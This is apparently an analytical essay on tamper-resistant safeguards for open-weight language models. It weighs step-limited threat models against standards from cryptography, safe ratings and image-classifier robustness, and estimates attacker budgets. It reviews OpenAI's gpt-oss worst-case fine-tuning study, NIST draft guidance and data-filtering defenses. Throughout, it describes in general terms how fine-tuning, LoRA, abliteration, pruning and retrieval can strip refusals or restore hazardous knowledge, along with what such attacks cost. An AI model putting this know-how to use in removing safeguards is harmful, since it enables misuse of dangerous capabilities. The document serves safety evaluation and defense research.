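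But the Latch team never claimed that defeating their safeguard would take as much effort as pretraining. If cryptographers judged attacks only against the designers' claim, a 2,000-step attack wouldn't break a 500-step claim. Their rule is strict because they also expect a cipher's claimed security to match the length of its key. A claim of only 40 bits of security for a cipher with a 128-bit key might be true, but nobody would have a reason to use that cipher. Henderson and colleagues and Deng and colleagues came closest to this standard when they compared their protected classifiers with models trained from random weights.

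Another candidate baseline is the effort of downloading a comparable model that has no safeguard. If such a model exists, downloading it takes almost no effort, so no attack on the defended model could take less and none would ever count as a break. The defense would perversely count as unbroken only because attackers had no need to attack it. This baseline also depends on what other developers release, so it can drop to almost zero in a day, whereas the number of possible AES keys never changes.

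For safeguards meant to remove knowledge, a more useful baseline is the amount of training needed to teach the subject to an otherwise identical model that never learned it. Suppose that teaching such a model virology takes 20,000 steps, but an attacker restores Latch's virology knowledge in 2,000 using the same data. The attack is outside the Latch team's budget, so it doesn't refute their claim, but it still reveals a certificational weakness because the faster recovery suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the weights. Researchers would have to measure this baseline by experiment, whereas they can calculate the number of possible keys.

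Cryptographers also exclude some kinds of attack. Before 2011, researchers had attacked the full versions of AES that use longer keys, but only by assuming that the attacker could obtain text encrypted under several keys related in a way the attacker had chosen. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that people didn't consider these attacks a threat to the use of AES because attackers can rarely meet that requirement. Abliteration can't be excluded on these grounds, because anyone with the weights can try it.

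### Safe ratings

Qi and colleagues use safe ratings as an example of security certified under a limited threat model. A TL-15 rating means a safe resisted expert attackers with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so the rating is still correct if a burglar opens the safe in an hour.

According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled testers have to open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches. They work from a list of permitted tools, which limits drills to half an inch in diameter. The clock runs only while they are using a tool.

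A safe fails if any attack succeeds within the time limit, even if the safe resists every other tool. Under a similar rule, TAR would fail even at 500 steps, because the LoRA attacks restored most of the model's biology accuracy.

The rating also depends on where the burglar attacks. TL-15 covers only the door and front face. UL (2009), which publishes the standard, lists separate classes for safes that resist attacks on the whole body and for those that also resist torches or explosives. Someone who quickly cuts through the back of a TL-15 safe therefore hasn't disproved its rating, just as someone who prunes Latch hasn't disproved the Latch team's claim. But the buyer of a safe, unlike a reader of the SEAM paper, can look up which attacks the rating excludes and can pay for a higher class.

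ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021) names three factors that determine whether someone can force their way into a building in a given time: the tools, the number of attackers, and the sophistication of the attack. A limit of 500 steps corresponds only to the time, so a complete rating for Latch would also have to specify the permitted kinds of fine-tuning, the number of attempts, and how much the attacker knows about the defense.

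Safes differ from open-weight models mainly in why the time matters. A 15-minute rating (TL-15) is useful to a buyer because burglars have to finish before someone comes. If a guard passes every ten minutes, TL-15 may be enough, but if the building is empty all weekend, it probably isn't. The buyer can't learn from the rating how long a burglar would have.

Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, explains that real burglaries also take much longer than the rated time because burglars stop, start again and change tools. Each pause gives someone more time to notice them. Attackers who fine-tune a model also spend time that the step count leaves out, such as time spent collecting data or trying different settings. But those delays don't put them at risk of being caught, because they are working on their own copy, like a burglar who has taken the safe home.

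### Image classifiers

The debate over image classifiers is the closest precedent, because its defenders also chose a numerical limit that critics deliberately exceeded. Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then held a contest for attacks within that limit.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, thought the limit was unrealistic and measured changes differently. If dᵢ is the change to pixel i, the two measures are:

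largest change (L∞) = max over i of |dᵢ|

total change (L1) = sum over i of |dᵢ|

Measuring the change to each pixel and measuring the total change can give very different results. Each image has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.3 stays within the contest's per-pixel limit but adds up to a total change of about 235. Turning 20 black pixels white exceeds the limit, although the total change is only 20.

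Sharma and Chen used an attack that keeps the total change small but lets individual pixels change as much as necessary. They created altered images using three undefended classifiers, then tested whether those images also fooled the Madry model. The table gives some of their results for attacks in which any wrong answer counted as a success. The changes are averaged over the successful images.

| Attack | Success rate | Largest change to any pixel | Total change |
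|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, which limits the largest change | 99.9% | 0.80 | 270.5 |
| Attack that limits the total change, stronger setting | 94.5% | 0.97 | 34.3 |
| Attack that limits the total change, milder setting | 39.9% | 0.80 | 19.2 |

At the stronger setting, the attack succeeded nearly as often as the standard one while making about an eighth of the total change. But these attacks went far beyond 0.3, so they don't refute Madry and colleagues' claim. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) cites a later study in which the Madry defense was the only one that attackers with full access to the model didn't break.

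Sharma and Chen did undermine the reason for the limit. A cap on the largest change is supposed to separate barely noticeable changes from noticeable ones. In the sample images, noise from the standard attack was obvious even at 0.3, while the other attack altered the digits less visibly despite exceeding the limit. This evidence is only suggestive, because they judged the images by eye and didn't report a test with other viewers.

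They also tried training the model to withstand larger changes. With a limit of 0.3, it classified 98.2% of normal images and 91.1% of attacked ones correctly. With a limit of 0.4, both figures fell to 11.35%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. So 0.3 was about the highest limit at which the training method worked, much as the TAR team's 500 steps was about as long as TAR resisted reliably.

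However, the limit for images was also fairly close to a natural maximum. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The limit of 0.3 was more than half of that. Open-weight defenses also have a natural maximum, the cost of pretraining, but their step limits are a tiny fraction of it.

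Carlini and colleagues apply their rule about threat models to Sharma and Chen's paper, which they cite as work that isn't a break but can show that a defense may have limited practical use. People who break defenses helped write the rule, so it wasn't just defenders protecting themselves. Carlini and Athalye, who wrote it with Madry and others, had each helped show that many published defenses were weaker than reported.

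Carlini and colleagues also ask defenders to justify their limits carefully and, if the purpose is security, to model a realistic adversary. A defender who claims general robustness should also test kinds of change that the defense wasn't built for, such as rotating the image.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that defenders hadn't met the requirement for realistic threat models. They counted well over fifty papers that used essentially the same rules, in which the attacker receives an image and may change it only slightly. They call these rules "toy games" because the rules aren't connected to any specific security concern. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that people couldn't detect, and found no compelling example.

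One common justification for the rules was that someone might subtly alter a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over would be much easier. People who illegally stream a boxing match do have to get past software that detects copyrighted video, but they can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind as long as the video is watchable.

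Carlini and colleagues accept that limits on pixel changes don't match real threats very well, but they defend these limits as a useful exercise because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. This argument is even stronger for step limits, because an attacker who can run 5,000 steps can always stop after 500.

The objection by Gilmer and colleagues only partly applies to open-weight models. The attacker's goal is realistic, since people do fine-tune downloaded models to remove refusals. But defenders would still need an example of an attacker who has to stop after 500 steps. Abliteration resembles knocking over the stop sign, because the attacker avoids the kind of attack the defense was built to stop.

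### Limits on effort

The 0.3 limit for image classifiers applies to the altered image the attacker produces, no matter how long it took to find. A step limit instead restricts how much work the attacker can do.

Open-weight researchers require the attacker's output, the modified model, to remain generally capable. This requirement is easy to justify because the attacker wants a capable model, just as someone who pirates a boxing match wants a watchable copy. A limit on training steps has no such connection to what the attacker wants.

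The 2019 guidelines are much less favorable to limits on an attacker's effort. Carlini and colleagues tell defenders to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will take as long as necessary to find the best attack. Attacks on images usually improve the altered image over many small iterations, and the guidelines say that few reasonable threat models would allow an attacker 100 iterations but not 1,000. Fine-tuning steps on a large model take more compute than these iterations, so the numbers don't apply directly. But it's equally hard to describe a realistic attacker who can run 500 fine-tuning steps but not 5,000.

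They also suggest doubling the number of iterations to check that the attack doesn't become more successful. TAR's 500-step tests fail this check, because some attacks that had looked harmless began to succeed at 1,000 steps.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, take the same position on newer defenses. They tested 12 that aim to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks designed for each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense should be judged by how it performs against the strongest possible attacker, whose computing budget is "not artificially restricted". Nasr and Carlini also worked on Qi and colleagues' study, which kept to the defenders' limits. These positions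 are consistent, since critics can test a claim as written and still think its limits are too narrow.

Nasr and colleagues accept that security can depend on computational difficulty, as it does in cryptography. But they don't think a defense is secure in that sense if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in 24 hours. In that time, eight GPUs that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could run about 350,000 steps of the kind used against TAR, or 700 times its revised limit.

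They also found that defenses trained against existing attacks failed against new ones. They note that earlier work on images achieved meaningful robustness only by generating attacks during training, and then only against the types of attack included. TAR does generate attacks during training, but its failure against LoRA fits the finding that robustness is limited to the types of attack included.

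Defenders of open-weight models can't adopt this standard literally, because an attacker with unlimited compute could pretrain a new model. Nasr and colleagues also say they wanted to know whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break. Under their standard, a 500-step test is therefore not enough to call TAR secure, but the standard doesn't measure how much the extra work for attackers is worth to a developer who only wants to make misuse harder.

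## What attacker does releasing the weights imply?

Anyone who downloads a model can attack it with any tool, try as often as they like in private, and publish the result. The step limits in the defense papers don't apply to these attackers. Their resources are still finite, though, and a developer can estimate what they could afford. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, before it released gpt-oss-120b. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend a million dollars or more on compute but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

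### What release gives the attacker

Casper and colleagues' paper has 22 authors, including people from both sides of the TAR and RepNoise disputes. Dan Hendrycks worked on TAR, Frank Rudzicz on RepNoise, and Peter Henderson on Qi and colleagues' critique of both. All 22 accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the dispute can only be about which attackers with limited resources a defense should have to stop.

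Each of these facts about an open release makes some limit on the attacker hard to justify:

| Fact about an open release | What attackers can do | Limit that is hard to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can monitor how people use the model | Fail any number of times without consequences | Number of attempts |
| Downloaders control the weights and the software around them | Modify the model in any way, or add tools such as web search | Kinds of attack |
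| The developer can't recall copies | Wait for better methods and cheaper compute | Methods known at the time of release |
| Anyone can share a modified copy | Download the result of somebody else's attack | Skill and money per user |

An attacker who has the weights can choose tools beyond fine-tuning, pruning and abliteration. Casper and colleagues also list merging the model with others, storing its weights at lower precision, and training a second model to imitate it. They say nobody has yet studied these attacks adversarially alongside tamper-resistant methods.

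An attacker may not have to change the model. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who built a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats. It could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or a scientific paper. Some unlearning methods stopped the model from using such texts, but they weren't tamper-resistant. So even if the Latch team had completely erased virology from their model, an attacker could try connecting it to a search engine.

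Released weights can't be recalled, so a safeguard has to face attacks that don't exist yet. A cap on training steps offers little protection against them, because people can learn to get more out of each step. With Qi and colleagues' learning-rate schedule, attacks reliably defeated TAR in 1,000 steps, where they had often failed before.

Time can also help the defender, because attackers may move on to newer models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so more capable open models soon follow any given release. If some of those lack safeguards, attackers will have little reason to keep working on the old model. A safeguard that lasted a year might then be nearly as useful as a permanent one, although the developer would be relying on other companies to release capable models without safeguards.

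### How much could an attacker afford?

The word "unbounded" fits an attacker's choice of methods much better than it fits their resources. Compute is the easiest resource to put a price on. A typical 1,000-step attack on TAR's 8-billion-parameter model takes about 7.9 × 10¹⁷ operations. On one GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, this would take:

7.9 × 10¹⁷ / (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1,975 seconds, or 33 minutes

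If the GPU rents for $2 an hour, which is an assumed price, the attack costs about $1.10. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that even if a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, running them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At the same price and speed, larger budgets go a long way:

| Spending on GPUs | Operations | Number of 1,000-step attacks | Share of the compute needed to pretrain the model |
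|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 9 | 0.001% |
| $1,000 | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | About 900 | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | 7.2 × 10²² | About 90,000 | 10% |
| $1 million | 7.2 × 10²³ | About 900,000 | 100% |

The last row is a problem for defenders who assume that their attacker can't afford pretraining, because someone with $1 million could pay for all the compute needed to pretrain this model. A model with 15 times as many parameters, trained on the same text, would need 15 times as much compute, and the same attacker would have far too little money. Whether an attacker can afford pretraining therefore depends on the size of the model as well as on the attacker.

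Besides money for GPUs, an attacker needs data and expertise to pretrain a model, and some of both to fine-tune one. Removing refusals takes little data, but teaching a model hazardous biology probably takes a large collection of specialist material. Wallace and colleagues say a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of their biology datasets, but Casper and colleagues think it's unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be in practice.

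### The marginal-risk argument

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. In 2024, NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended assessing open-weight models by their marginal risk. The aim is to avoid restricting open models more than alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks, according to the rationale quoted by SIIA (2024), a software industry association that supports the approach.

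On this view, the assumed attacker already has a search engine, several closed models they might trick into helping, and every open model released so far. If Latch without its safeguard would give that person nothing new, it doesn't matter much whether removing the safeguard takes 500 steps or 5,000.

The argument depends on facts that are still unsettled. NTIA says it "remains unclear" how the information that open models provide about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons compares with what closed models and search engines provide. Casper and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, say much the same about the marginal risk of open-weight models in general. A developer therefore can't assume that the marginal risk is zero just because other models exist.

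Marginal risks can add up to a dangerous total even when developers judge each one correctly. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test of hazardous skills, and each new release scores 3 points higher than the last. Each developer can say that their model adds little, but after ten releases the best score is 70%. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

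### Inheriting a skilled attacker's work

The usual reply to "most attackers are unskilled" is that they don't need skill if someone else publishes a modified copy. Let C be the cost of the cheapest attack that works, counting skill as well as money, and Bᵢ the amount that user i can spend. If all users had to do their own attacks, user i would succeed only when C ≤ Bᵢ. When people can share their results, the condition becomes:

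C ≤ max(Bᵢ, B_pub)

where B_pub is the most that anyone willing to publish a modified copy can spend. The average attacker's resources then hardly matter. If 1,000 people have the necessary skill and each has an independent 0.5% chance of removing the safeguard and publishing the result, there's a 99.3% chance that at least one of them will.

People do publish such copies. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the same research, the speaker explains that offenders prefer these models because they run offline on the user's own device, where moderation and detection are unlikely.

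This evidence is strongest for safeguards that take little effort to remove. It doesn't show that someone would spend a million dollars restoring a model's knowledge of biological weapons and then give the model away. A government or criminal group that restored this knowledge might prefer to keep the model secret. People who download a modified copy get its abilities but not the expertise of whoever modified it, so they may still be unable to use it for anything complicated.

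### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues assumed that attackers could remove gpt-oss's refusals, and asked how dangerous the model would be afterward. Their attacker knows machine learning, can collect specialist data, has good reinforcement learning software, and has a compute budget of "7 figures USD". To approximate this attacker, they used the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

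The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while preserving its score on a test of graduate-level science. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks a third risk, AI self-improvement, but the researchers left it out because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and that a little extra training wouldn't change this.

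Wallace and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether either version would reach OpenAI's "High" level. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating a known biological threat. They used OpenAI's closed model o3 as a reference because OpenAI had already judged it below High. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to estimate its marginal risk.

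For the biology version, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it public and internal biology datasets. They noticed early on that it was worst at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained the model to spot them. The results were:

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
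| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with a browser |

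The fine-tuned model did better than human experts at the long answers but worse at finding errors in protocols. Before fine-tuning, it scored zero on the long answers because it refused to give them, so a test of the released model alone would have badly underestimated what an attacker could get from it.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles, but its score on a separate set of professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, every model they tested scored 0% without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help, and most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

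They also estimated the model would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They think a well-funded attacker might be able to make that many attempts in private, such as when searching public source code for vulnerabilities, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. Working in private therefore helps an attacker use the model as well as remove its safeguards.

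Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that was already openly available, but wouldn't significantly advance it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach High in either area. OpenAI released the weights in August 2025.

### What the gpt-oss study leaves uncertain

The study measured the best attack that one team managed to build, which may not be the worst case its title refers to. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that limited training data and fairly simple tools may have kept them from reaching the model's maximum capability. They also didn't try further pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on about twice as much biology data, and found little difference in biology scores.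 This suggests, though only indirectly, that adding the documents back wouldn't easily make an attack much stronger.

The comparison with other open models probably errs in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its competitors, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models, and gpt-oss may add even less risk than they measured. The conclusion about marginal risk is therefore somewhat better supported than the conclusion that gpt-oss falls below High.

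METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and raised a problem with the High threshold. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA, so the judgment that o3 and gpt-oss were below High seemed to depend heavily on that one test. METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't say what they are. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, but they can't check whether o3 was below High.

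METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight as implemented. Those eight include five of the six that METR considered most urgent, and METR regards the sixth, on the criteria for High, as partially addressed. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says this didn't change its conclusions.

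OpenAI didn't ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. This exclusion, which appears in a footnote, is the one that matters most here. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then releases the new weights. The start-up needn't intend any harm, and people with no money or skill could download its version. Wallace and colleagues mention that harmful capabilities could be a by-product of legitimate scientific training, but only within the budget they assumed. The start-up is another case of the B_pub problem, because the limit on the attacker's resources has to apply to everyone who might publish a modified copy.

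Still, their attacker is far more realistic than one who stops after 500 steps. OpenAI could release the model even assuming that its refusals would fail, because it judged the model too weak to be very dangerous without them. But Wallace and colleagues write that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High. They think developers will then probably need new approaches, such as methods that prevent harmful fine-tuning, and cite TAR as an example. A developer who relied on such a method would have to test it against the same million-dollar attacker, and no defense paper described so far comes close to doing so.

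### What developers report and what official guidance asks

Few other developers have reported tests like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language and multimodal model families released between January and October 2025. They found a tampering test only in the gpt-oss documentation, and no mention of tamper-resistant training in any of the ten. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the developers may have done more than they reported.

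A more recent example is Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released on August 10, 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The model card, Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, lists harmful content, autonomous actions, privacy, and severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks as the four main areas of risk evaluation, but not tampering. Meta rates the cyber risk as moderate or lower because Muse Glimmer is generally weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, an earlier model with the same rating. This comparison is reasonable evidence about the model as released, but it doesn't show how much an attacker could improve the model by fine-tuning it.

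Meta also ran some of its safety tests on Muse Glimmer combined with filters for prompts and answers, and it strongly recommends that people who deploy the model add such protections. This is good advice for a company building a product, but an attacker will run the model without them.

The most detailed US government guidance is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1. It's voluntary and still a draft. NIST took comments on the second version until March 15, 2025, and *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), updated in March 2026, still describes it as a draft.

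The draft asks developers to describe, before training a model, who might misuse it, what steps they would have to take, and which of those steps the model would help with, rather than naming one attacker that every developer should assume. The same capability can require several profiles, since a criminal organization and a national government might use it differently. The draft also asks developers to consider how many malicious actors there are and what other tools they have. It applies only to marginal risk, so it incorporates NTIA's approach.

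Its advice on testing is more demanding than most defense papers' practice. Developers should compare their testers' expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant attacker. If the testers have less, developers should consider compensating, for example by giving them more access or an easier task. Testers should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and developers should consider attackers who have the weights. Developers should also consider that instructions for getting around a safeguard may become public. This last recommendation addresses part of the inheritance problem.

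Suppose the Latch team decided that their most worrying attacker was a small group with $1,000 to spend on GPUs. That would buy about 900 attacks of 1,000 steps each on a model the size of TAR's. Under the NIST draft, the team could still limit their tests to twenty runs of up to 500 steps, but when interpreting the results they would have to account for the difference between those tests and what the attacker could do, rather than treat 500 steps as the attacker's limit.

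But the draft lets each developer choose which attacker to prepare for, so two companies could both follow it and plan for attackers with very different budgets. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI policy in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found that safety practices differ widely across developers and jurisdictions. It also found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

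## Is a defense that only raises the attacker's cost worth having?

A safeguard that only makes an attack more expensive still protects a model from people who can't afford the attack and from people who would otherwise remove the safeguard by accident. It does much less once someone pays for the attack and publishes the result. Its value depends on how much it adds to the attack's cost, whether each attacker has to pay that cost or can reuse someone else's result, and how much less useful it makes the model. Few defense papers quantify the added cost.

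### Who a higher price stops

Suppose removing a model's safeguard costs $5 in GPU time, and a defense raises that to $5,000. A teenager with a grudge could find $5 but probably not $5,000. Many people who do have the money wouldn't spend it on an attack that might fail.

Some people remove safeguards by accident. A company that fine-tunes a chat model on its own documents isn't looking for settings that defeat a defense, so even a weak defense may preserve the safeguards. Hossain and colleagues found that after harmless fine-tuning, a Llama model with a defense called CRL averaged 0.26 for harmfulness on the StrongREJECT scale, against 0.35 without it. After malicious attacks, the model averaged 0.85 with or without CRL.

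Delay is also worth something, as long as somebody uses the time. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, a six-month delay lets the software's owners find and fix some of those flaws first.

### When one person pays for everybody

The case against cost-raising defenses is that attackers have to pay only once. If n people use the same stripped copy, and removing the safeguard costs C, then:

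cost per user = C / n

If 1,000 people split the $5,000 cost of one attack, each pays $5, the same as it would have cost each of them to attack the undefended model alone, so sharing cancels the defense's thousandfold increase in price. In practice, one person would probably pay the $5,000 and the other 999 would pay nothing.

This comparison is a little unfair to the defense, because people could also share a stripped copy of the undefended model. The total cost would then be $5 without the defense and $5,000 with it. Downloaders pay nothing either way, but the defense may make them wait longer for the first copy. If 200 people would spend $5 to publish one, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any given week, there is an 87% chance that a copy appears in the first week. If only two of them would spend $5,000, the average wait is about 50 weeks.

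People are likely to share a modified model when many others want it and publishing it carries little risk. Models with their refusals removed fit this description, and people have already published thousands of them. Sharing is less likely when only a few people could use the model, or when publishing it would help the attacker's rivals or attract police attention. Models with restored knowledge of biological weapons fit this second description much better, apart from cases like METR's biology start-up.

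Attackers can also save others some of the work without releasing the model. Publishing a working method saves others the experiments but not the GPU time, and publishing a good dataset saves them from having to collect one.

Raising the attacker's cost is therefore a better reason to use safeguards on hazardous knowledge than to use trained refusal. The case is stronger if the safeguard has survived a large attack, as one kind of safeguard on hazardous knowledge has.

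### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about hazardous biology from the training data and then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models never learned most of the hazardous material, whereas RepNoise and TAR are meant to suppress what a finished model has already learned.

The filter has two stages. The first searches all the training text for key terms that another language model listed from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and needed no further check. The second stage uses a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labeled examples, to judge the rest. Running the full filter took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

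A stricter filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document containing two or more of the terms. This removed about 8% of the main training text and 9% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. All the models were trained on 550 billion tokens, so the ones given filtered data went through some of it twice.

For comparison, the researchers trained an unfiltered model and applied two existing defenses to it. One was circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes hazardous text. The other combined it with latent adversarial training, which trains the model to behave well while an adversary disturbs those signals. They left out TAR, which they considered resource-intensive and delicate. Earlier studies had also found that TAR damaged the model.

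They then attacked each model with two passes through the hazardous documents, a total of 305 million tokens and nearly 10,000 steps. They did this four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the other defenses. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left their biology scores unchanged, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same harmless training.

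An attack counts as "resisted" here if the model's WMDP-Bio score stays below the baseline, which is the standard in *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, where O'Brien worked. A model could relearn a good deal of biology and still meet that standard.

The filtered models did worse than a rival defense in one tampering test, which used multiple-choice questions and altered the models' internal signals directly. The attack failed when the models couldn't see the choices, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Their suspicion is reasonable, because they found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Scores in other studies that use the full test may reflect such tricks rather than knowledge, especially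 scores in the 40s.

Filtered models can still use text supplied in the prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions generated from the abstracts of biology papers. Adding circuit breaking kept the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning when the abstract was also in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right paper could read it themselves, so a model that repeats its contents adds little. This argument holds for questions with a one-line answer, but it is less reassuring for a model that can combine fifty papers into a plan, an ability their test doesn't measure.

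Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behavior. They tested another team's models, which were trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggest this is because precise facts come from a small part of the training text, while a model can be rude or compliant without being trained on any particular text.

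### What 10,000 steps cost

Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. At the rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier, that comes to:

17 hours × 2 GPUs × $2 = $68

The best evidence in this field that a defense withstands a large attack budget comes from an attack that used less than $100 of computing. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is "not a very large amount" and that a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost.

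They expect data to be the main obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they estimate that good attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars, plus experts' time. Truly dangerous data might be even harder to collect, though they admit that nobody knows how the effort put into a dataset relates to its effect.

If they are right, almost all of the attacker's cost is in the dataset, which is also the easiest part to share. It needs to be assembled only once and then works on every model. O'Brien and colleagues didn't have to spend $200,000 because they used documents Li and colleagues had already collected, which researchers can apply to use. A developer who relies on such data being scarce is assuming that nobody will leak a more dangerous collection.

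Whether the filtered models would survive 20,000 or 100,000 steps is still unknown. Work on biological models, which train on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, gives some reason for doubt. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models trained without viral proteins. Fine-tuning on those proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, although bigger models took more compute. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes a filtered model whose internal signals, without any fine-tuning, predicted how dangerous a virus was about as well as an unfiltered model's did. These results don't show that filtering would fail in a language model, because related sequences may reveal more about each other than related texts do.

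Results for language models are better but harder to turn into a price. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they filtered individual tokens, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both figures measure the model's knowledge at release, not what an attacker would spend to teach it the missing material. Rathi and Radford also report that filtering has a tenfold advantage over a leading unlearning method against fine-tuning attacks.

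Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compare attack costs in *DETER*. They filtered out medical text and also trained the model, during pretraining, to become worse at predicting it. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as a model protected by filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, an attack that cost $68 would cost about $1,400. There is no evidence yet that it would, since the model size and subject both differ.

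Filtering can also fail for practical reasons. Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case where it was ineffective, and think that whether filtering works may depend on details that developers rarely publish, such as how much text they removed.

### Measuring the cost instead of asserting it

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench so that researchers could compare models under the same attacks. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result within their 10% limit on lost ability, measured with MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test. Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT in its worst case.

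Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that other teams had defended and released. The undefended version reached 0.88 in the worst case and CRL reached 0.87. TAR did best, at about 0.76, but it had lost much of its general ability before any attack.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) hardly changed the average result of malicious attacks on either chat model. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

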